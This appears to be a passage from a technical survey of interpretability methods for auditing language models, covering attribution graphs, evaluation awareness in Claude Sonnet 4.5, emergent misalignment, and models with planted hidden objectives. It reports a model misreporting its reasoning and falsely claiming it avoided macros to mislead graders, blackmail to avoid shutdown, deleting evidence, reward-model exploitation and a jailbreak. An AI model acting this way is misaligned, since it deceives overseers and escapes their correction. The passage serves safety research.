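After finding this representation in the middle, the researchers traced its effects forward. They built another graph for the word "like" and found that the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", Claude finished the line with "a powerful habit". The trace had begun at the output, but the researchers needed middle-out work to show that the planned word also shapes the words before it.

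The table gives the effects of changing the features on the line break while keeping the second line fixed up to "starving".

| Change | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit (81%), habit (19%) |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit (95%) |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" (7%), rat (6%) |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar (35%), cobra (21%) |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and add an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee (42%), flea (10%) |

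The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a "green" feature taken from another poem, and repeated this at different positions in the text. This intervention affected the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

It is less clear how often Claude plans. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the dictionary lacked features for the planned words or Claude wrote the lines without a plan, and the researchers can't tell which from the graphs.

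### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Developers and users often read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude's written reasoning with attribution graphs on three short problems. In all three, Claude wrote the digit 8 at a crucial step, so the researchers could trace the same token each time.

One problem was to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. Claude wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph contained features for computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

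The other two problems replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute directly. In one version, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a value of −0.8939. The graph showed only what looked like a guess, although the researchers can't rule out a computation that their features didn't capture.

In the other version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. According to the graph, Claude got the 8 by working backward. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for 4 divided by 5, which promoted "8". Suppressing any of the five groups in this circuit stopped "8" from being the most likely next token.

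The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer, while on the square-root problem it always reached the right one. This test alone would have revealed the dependence, without access to the model's activations. The graph also shows how the suggestion affected the written steps, but it doesn't explain why Claude used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

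Claude's account of simple addition was also wrong. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In the graph, one path estimated the sum as roughly 92, while another used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95. Claude could have learned to describe addition from people's explanations but learned to do it another way, which would explain the mismatch without deception.

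These cases suggest that the method could help with safety audits, and Lindsey and colleagues also applied it to a model with a planted hidden objective. But they chose the cosine problems with a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor who doesn't know which answer to suspect has a harder job.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even those cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the whole picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up tests.

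Each graph explains one output token on one prompt, and the analyst must choose both. This suits a question with a one-word answer, but in a long response it is often unclear which token matters. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. If a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger, a graph of an ordinary prompt won't show how the misbehavior arises. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that makes it easier for anyone to build graphs for popular open models, but the analyst must still choose the prompt and token.

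Error terms can also end a trace early. For one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens. The problem is much worse with unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find out what triggered Claude's refusal.

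The graphs contain only active features, so they are little help in explaining why something didn't happen. In one attack, a user asked Claude to join the initials of four words and explain how to make the result. Claude spelled out "BOMB" and began to comply before refusing a sentence later. The graph showed that Claude assembled the letters separately, without any features for the whole word, but not why it didn't refuse once it had written the word. The researchers had to guess that a feature for making bombs, as opposed to bombs in general, was inactive. When they activated such a feature, Claude refused immediately.

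The transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output through different steps from the MLP's own. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it leaves out a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If Claude has that stage, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

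Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict how ablating one feature affects another and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also applied the same intervention to the corrected replacement and the real model. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

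Lindsey and colleagues think the current method would very likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, so an auditor who finds no problem with it should become only slightly less suspicious of the model.

### Why the model attended there

Because attention is frozen, the graph sometimes omits the interesting part of the explanation. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, not why the model attended to it. Wang and colleagues traced the causes of attention in GPT-2 by patching the paths into a head's query, but they needed sentences designed for the task.

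Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to do this with features. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so if SAEs write each residual stream as a sum of features, the head's score for two tokens becomes a sum over pairs of features, along with bias and error terms:

score = Σ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + …

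Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending token, aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at a token that might receive attention, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to find which heads to examine.

This required Kamath and colleagues to give up transcoders in this version of the method, because two transcoder features can be many layers apart and the number of possible routes through the attention heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. They instead trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and traced only between neighbouring layers. However, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for inputs very close to the one studied.

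In the Aunt Sally sentence, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features, Claude predicted other common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads because others compensated, much like GPT-2's backup heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads more than halved the number needed.

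Claude answers "yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "no" when asked if it is red. The researchers expected it to recall the fruit's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

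The method still doesn't fully explain attention. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so a complete explanation would include why the other tokens received less, but the researchers can find such effects only by inspecting the attention scores manually. Error terms also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found "correct answer" features that direct attention to the right option, but error terms hid much of how the model had identified it as correct.

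### Using a feature's connections to predict its effects

Labelling a feature from the text that activates it is unreliable. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes this way even for addition, where they could check every pair of numbers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported a preliminary study of whether a feature's connections to later features are a better guide to its effects.

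The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connects to features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

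The weights between features are not enough to find such connections, because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers therefore adjusted the weight V from feature i to feature j for how often the two are active together, using a measure from *Circuit Tracing*:

adjusted weight = V · E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

E is an average over many texts. If the features are never active together, E[aᵢ aⱼ] is zero and the connection disappears. This also removes connections where one feature matters because it always keeps another inactive.

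To test whether connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a particular prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features by how likely they were to do this. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, the right feature's position was 0.457 when Claude was given only the text that activated each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved this to 0.446, while adding its connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, it was 0.355.

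That is a modest gain on a small test, and it leaves most of the problem unsolved. But the researchers also tried the idea on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting out of desperation, while the others were linked to discussing it. Of these features, only that one led the model to blackmail when strengthened. An auditor who begins with a suspicious feature should therefore trace it forward before relying on its label.

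Finding the right feature is also difficult because there are so many. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 noted that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. The researchers tried averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE. A model judge preferred the resulting features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they distinguished one turn from nine others with only 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features.

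### Training a network that is easier to trace

A circuit made of learned features may reflect the dictionary as well as the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI avoided the dictionary by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

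The researchers wrote 20 small Python tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, holding everything outside it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the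 network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging the output of an open-bracket detector over the preceding tokens. If the detector gives 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and even the unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is strong evidence that the model uses this circuit.

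The researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. A replication found evidence that the pruning method can produce misleading circuits. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones. The researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two models' activations, but the results are preliminary.

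Pruning for a task still requires the analyst to choose a behaviour first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without doing so. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

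recovery = 1 − (error with the rule − normal error) / (error without the weight − normal error)

Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. The researchers also restored the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, which should recover very little. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 0.75, and its opposite no more than 0.25. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on text that the language model had not seen.

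By this standard, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The method also depends on the text the researchers use, so it could miss a weight that matters only after a rare trigger.

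## Evaluation awareness and emergent misalignment: starting from the middle

An attribution graph starts from a token the analyst has chosen to explain. A safety auditor may have no such token, because auditors often worry about what a model would do in untested situations. The auditor can instead work middle-out, for example by starting from the model's representation of being tested.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of this kind on a production model. Anthropic examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents tests, and OpenAI examined why training GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject made it broadly malicious.

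### Finding a direction with contrasting prompts

The simplest way to find a representation is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the average activations:

d = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁻)

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and token. The n prompts x⁺ have the property of interest, and the n prompts x⁻ lack it.

For example, a layer might have only two neurons. Two prompts that describe tests give activations of (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two that describe real situations give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, d, is (2, 0). The second neuron varies with something else, such as the topic, but its average is the same in both groups, so it doesn't affect d. An analyst who used only the first test prompt and the last real one would get (3, −2), which mixes the topic with the property.

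Closely matched prompts reduce this problem. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* used 200 pairs for each concept related to jealousy, and the prompts in each pair differed only in that concept. It also extracted a placebo direction for the day of the week, which should have no bearing on jealousy.

A linear probe finds a direction by training on labelled examples. It estimates the probability that an activation has the property:

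p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training fits w and b to the labels. If w is the direction d above, w·h is 8 and 4 for the test prompts and 2 for both real ones, so b = −3 separates them. Training may produce a different direction, because it fits whatever separates the labels best, including accidental differences between the two sets.

Neither method shows that the model uses the direction. To find out, analysts steer:

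h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the representation and a negative one suppresses it. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the result means little without a comparison to random vectors of the same length.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If an analyst doesn't know which concept to look for, training can suggest one. In model diffing, the analyst runs two versions of a model on the same prompts, describes both with the same SAE, and calculates how much each feature changed:

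Δᵢ = average fᵢ after training − average fᵢ before training

The features with the largest changes are candidates for explaining any change in behaviour, but many of them will be irrelevant. When Anthropic compared two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary chat questions, most of the features that had increased represented conversation formatting. The method also requires a dictionary that fits both versions, which is easier to find after a short round of fine-tuning than a long one.

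### Putting activations into words

Someone still has to work out what a direction or feature means. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations directly. The analyst writes a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At an early layer, the activation v under study is added to the placeholder's own activation h, after scaling to the same length:

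h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. It trains on about a million examples of answering questions about a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), doing yes-or-no classification, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations it receives. It can also interpret the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, although it never trained on such differences.

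An oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text, as any language model could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the text doesn't contain the answer. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, and asked for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The fine-tuned models got more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions right, so the oracles missed most of what the models could state. Some of that information may not have been in the activations, however. The oracles also frequently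 guess wrong without expressing doubt, because their training doesn't teach them to express it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. Their method trains two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

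‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Both copies first practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is enough to account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions, raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

The reward depends on reconstruction, not truth, and the explanations contain many made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they described a text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could measure these rates only for claims about the prompt, because claims about what the model suspects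 or intends can't be checked against the text. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

Editing the explanations gives some evidence that they describe things the model uses. The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment about the carrot and the rabbit on Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation and made matching changes throughout. They then converted the original and edited versions into activations and steered the model along the difference. This worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

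### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness means recognising that a situation is a test. It matters because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit of the model's internal representations, which the company believed was the first of its kind for a frontier model.

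The audit had to address a problem with Anthropic's 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80 per cent it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Discarding those transcripts would solve the problem only if Claude always mentions a test when it recognises one.

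The researchers looked for unspoken recognition by training an SAE on the model's middle layer and comparing the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several of the ten features whose activations increased most on tests of misconduct related to fake or fictional content. The researchers investigated four features, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". For the honeypots, they measured activations only on the prompts, so Claude's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

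None of these features directly represents "this is a test". The researchers inferred the connection from the text that activates them. The same top-ten lists included features for refusals, word fragments and the punctuation of data files, which they did not pursue, so they chose features by judgement as well as by ranking.

They added six more features, such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four contrast directions. Each direction came from a single pair of prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one, so averaging could not remove accidental differences between the prompts. The problem is most obvious when one prompt has a sentence about testing and the other has nothing in its place.

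A separate method, which works on outputs instead of activations, pointed the same way. It exaggerates the difference between two models' logits:

amplified logit = new + α(new − old)

With α = 1, a token whose logit rose from 1 to 2 gets a logit of 3. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a model that mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its response.

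### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the representations

The researchers suppressed the 14 directions one at a time, at every token. On the honeypots, suppressing any of them made Claude mention tests less often, and suppressing some led it to misbehave.

| Test | Claude mentions a test | Misconduct, normal | Misconduct, suppressed | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
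| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one honeypot, company emails reveal that Claude has been giving students the firm's proprietary techniques. A scan will soon expose this, but Claude can delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refuses and doesn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, Claude did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of a test contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't discuss whether to delete them. Claude usually does discuss such a choice when it misbehaves without steering, so the intervention may simply have damaged its reasoning.

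As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests by less, and none of the ten produced any misconduct. The result is good evidence that steering strength alone doesn't explain the effects, but weaker evidence that the chosen features are special, because ten is a small sample. If one random feature in four could produce misconduct, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. The contrast directions also varied in length, so the random features were not a matched control for them. The researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error to make the effects as visible as possible without making Claude incoherent.

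The highest rate, 8 to 9 per cent, was the largest effect of 14 directions on one set of artificial scenarios, and most of the directions gave between 0 and 5 per cent. It shows that a score of zero on the honeypots depended partly on representations that may be less active outside a test, but it doesn't estimate how often Claude would misbehave in real use.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with 50 longer scenarios run by an auditing model. Suppressing the model's representation of "fake or suspicious content", or of the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random features. In one scenario, Claude trained a content filter on user data marked "Do Not Use", even though it wrote that this violated the rules. In most cases it complied with harmful instructions or went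 along with a leading situation, and the researchers saw no sign of it pursuing its own aims.

### How far the explanation of evaluation awareness reaches

Steering links the representations forward to behaviour but doesn't reveal the steps between them. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient, which requires no intention to deceive. Alternatively, some directions may represent both tests and good behaviour, so that suppressing them removes both. The researchers consider this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention ethics, but they can't rule it out. They say they don't understand the mechanism and recommend tracing circuits to find it.

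The analysis also traces the causes only part of the way back. The features grew between two snapshots, so something in post-training strengthened them, but the comparison doesn't identify which examples did so. Scenarios that Anthropic used in training are one plausible source, because the honeypots closely resemble them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic therefore thinks the ability existed early in post-training and the recognition became more prominent later.

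The features correlated only weakly with Claude's ordinary behaviour. The researchers collected ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the final model gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the snapshot's responses that didn't mention one, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, and did even worse when the researchers measured them on the prompts alone. Suppressing a feature can evidently change what Claude does, but natural variation in these features explains little of why it misbehaves in one run and not another.

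The earlier snapshot was also more sensitive to suppression. Its rate of misconduct sometimes exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4, while the final model's never did. Anthropic takes this as evidence that later training improved Claude's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. A case with a known answer would test the method better, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations.

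### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) began with a known behaviour and looked for its explanation inside the model. Earlier that year, Jan Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI study reproduced it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

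The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the original GPT-4o, before its training as an assistant. They then narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activations increased, averaged over nine misaligned models. They kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the normal GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
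3. They tried up to 15 strengths for each of the 40, using the strongest one that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and selected the ten most effective features.

The feature with the greatest effect ranked tenth by how much it increased during fine-tuning. An analyst who looked only at the top of the list could have chosen the wrong explanation.

Feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chatbot conversations, it activates on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, and especially on those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. If we pick one such prompt and one harmless prompt at random, the feature's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak 96 per cent of the time. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including sarcastic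 bad advice.

Steering toward the toxic persona made the normal GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These tests in both directions, on different models, are stronger evidence than a change in activation alone. The other 990 candidates also provide a comparison, but they weren't a random sample, because their activation had also increased during fine-tuning.

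Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature. Wang and colleagues regard this link as suggestive, since they trained only one model per dataset for the comparison and don't know how the features interact.

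### Using the persona feature as a warning

The change in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. But the researchers had selected the feature using several of the same models, so its behaviour on datasets that mixed good and bad examples is a better test. Feature 10 rose noticeably with only 5 per cent bad data, while misaligned answers appeared only when bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

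Feature 10, the toxic persona, didn't respond to every fault. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, including benign ones, sometimes produced incoherent answers, some of which the grader classed as malicious. Feature 10 was not very active in those models. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, but an auditor who monitored only that feature would have missed it.

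The original search also relied on questions already known to reveal the problem. A second ranking used only examples from the training data, to test what an auditor could find without those questions. The toxic persona came 58th, and three sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. An auditor who read through the top 100 would have come across all four, but two of the ten important features were not in the top 1,000. Without a known behaviour to measure, the auditor would also have no obvious way to do the steering step that picked out feature 10.

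### Tracing the persona back to training text

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from the text it was first trained on, including malicious ones. A malicious character is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model match the bad examples. The character's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

They tested part of this by steering the normal GPT-4o toward the toxic persona without changing its weights. This lowered the model's error in predicting every set of incorrect advice and raised it for almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature is therefore one way for training on incorrect advice to reduce this error. The experiment doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed or how, and the researchers say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the feature.

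The texts that activate a feature are also only a clue to its origin. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for a more systematic way to link features to text. They compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning and again found that features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and deception became more active. Steering single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those most closely connected to the features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. The search identifies associated text, but the most direct evidence that this text created the features would come from training a model without it.

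A feature found in a misaligned model could be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then intervening on them and comparing the results with those from random directions. OpenAI's dictionary also predates the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably didn't create the toxic persona from nothing.

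Another explanation is that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests distinguishing the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as various characters the way it did before. If the assistant still becomes malicious while the characters stay distinct, a shift toward a bad character is enough to explain emergent misalignment.

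Thirty-five steps of training on secure code were enough to almost eliminate misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code, and training on good health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature didn't return to its original level. Light retraining may therefore hide the broad misalignment while leaving some of the tendency to write insecure code.

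### Internal representations in the audits of 2026

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and one case shows how starting from the middle can lead back to a cause. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of the activations mentioned the language long before the model started writing in it, as if the user must be a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness, by contrast, did not identify the training examples responsible.

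In the other, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed those for the calculator's result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

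During an audit, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though nothing in the model's written output did. Without other evidence, that description could be an invention. The researchers tested the general idea on Opus 4.6 with a prompt that asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the explanation to describe a penalty and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd answers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. However, Claude's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment appeared not to work through Anthropic's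 public interface.

The same tool can also measure evaluation awareness. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the tool's explanation of any of them described a test. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. For comparison, the measure flagged 4 per cent of a sample of Anthropic's own coding sessions, and all the flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model toward a representation of being tested, fell when they steered away from it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

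These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often Claude recognises that it is being evaluated. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, apparently because it samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The card describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

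### Emotion concepts

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts in LLMs*, a summary from DAIR.AI's online academy, reports that there were 171 directions and that strengthening the one for "desperation" made Claude more likely to blackmail someone or exploit flaws in how a task was scored. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that such representations may develop because training pushes models to act like a character with human traits.

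The steering results show that the desperation direction can affect what Claude does, but they don't show that Claude feels desperate. The label "desperation" also isn't enough to identify which representation matters, since only one of the desperation features that Anthropic later tested in Claude Haiku 4.5 led to blackmail.

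## Hidden objectives: strategies tested on models with planted behaviours

Anthropic could not check its account of evaluation awareness against a known answer, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had acquired the trait in ordinary training. In an auditing game, researchers create a known answer by planting a flaw in a model, then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. These games are the closest thing to a direct test of where an analyst should start. However, the researchers did not assign auditors to a strategy in any of them, so the evidence comes from what the auditors chose to do and which tools they had.

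### A model trained to please its reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers by imitating human judgements. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a chatbot may learn to exploit them even when this makes its answers worse. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of exploiting such mistakes.

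The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. They trained Claude on articles, memos and other documents about these biases and the fictional Oxford study that had catalogued them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to avoid revealing why it did so.

Claude also began to exploit the five biases that the researchers had left out of this second stage. When a news article in the prompt described a new reward-model bias, Claude sometimes followed it, and did so more than when the article attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Without the documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour. The researchers concluded that Claude had learned a general objective, not just 47 separate habits.

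### Four teams look for the objective

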